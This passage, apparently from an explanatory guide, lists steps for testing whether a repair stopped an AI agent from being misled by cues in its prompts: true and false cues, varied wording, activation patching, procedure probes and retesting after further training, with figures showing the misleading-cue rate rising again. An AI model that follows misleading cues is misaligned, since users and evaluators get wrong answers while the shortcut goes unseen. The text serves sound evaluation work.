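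2. **Use true and false cues on the same tasks.** Include tasks that the agent gets right without a cue and tasks that it gets wrong. Report the loss of influence separately for each kind of cue. If the prompt states a source's reliability, test values above and below the agent's own chance of being right.

3. **Change the wording and position.** Put the cue before the task, within it and at the end. Include paraphrases, opposites and any instruction used in the repair. With access to activations, also choose prompts that put the network in a state similar to the one in training.

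4. **Measure performance without the cue.** Check accuracy and how often the agent chooses each answer or action. If it has a new favourite, use the stricter count described above. Score the answers the agent writes, not its first-token probabilities.

5. **Try unseen kinds of cue.** A new question with the old hint tests something different from a new kind of hint. Report each kind separately, since an average can hide a cue that has become stronger.

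6. **Repeat the internal test.** Patch the original cue route on the remaining errors, with random components as a control, and separate old cues from new ones. Then use the procedure probe on cases that the repair fixed, to see whether the agent now works out the answer.

7. **Retest after further training.** When Gupta and colleagues gave the repaired models 125 steps of ordinary instruction training, the rate at which the trained cue misled Llama after RMCT rose from 4% to 19%. The original Llama also rose, from 56% to 70%, so the same training should be given to an unrepaired copy for comparison.

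The developer should set the pass marks in advance. If the true rate of harmful flips were 1%, a test of 300 independent pairs would still show none about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

An agent that passes steps 2 to 5 can do the task without the cue, is not misled by false cues and still benefits from true ones, at least for the kinds of task and cue tested. An untested cue may still trigger the shortcut. If patching the old route no longer changes the answer, that route probably no longer carries the tested cues, but another route may have replaced it. A positive probe result suggests that the agent now runs its general procedure, but only an intervention can show that its answer depends on the procedure's result.
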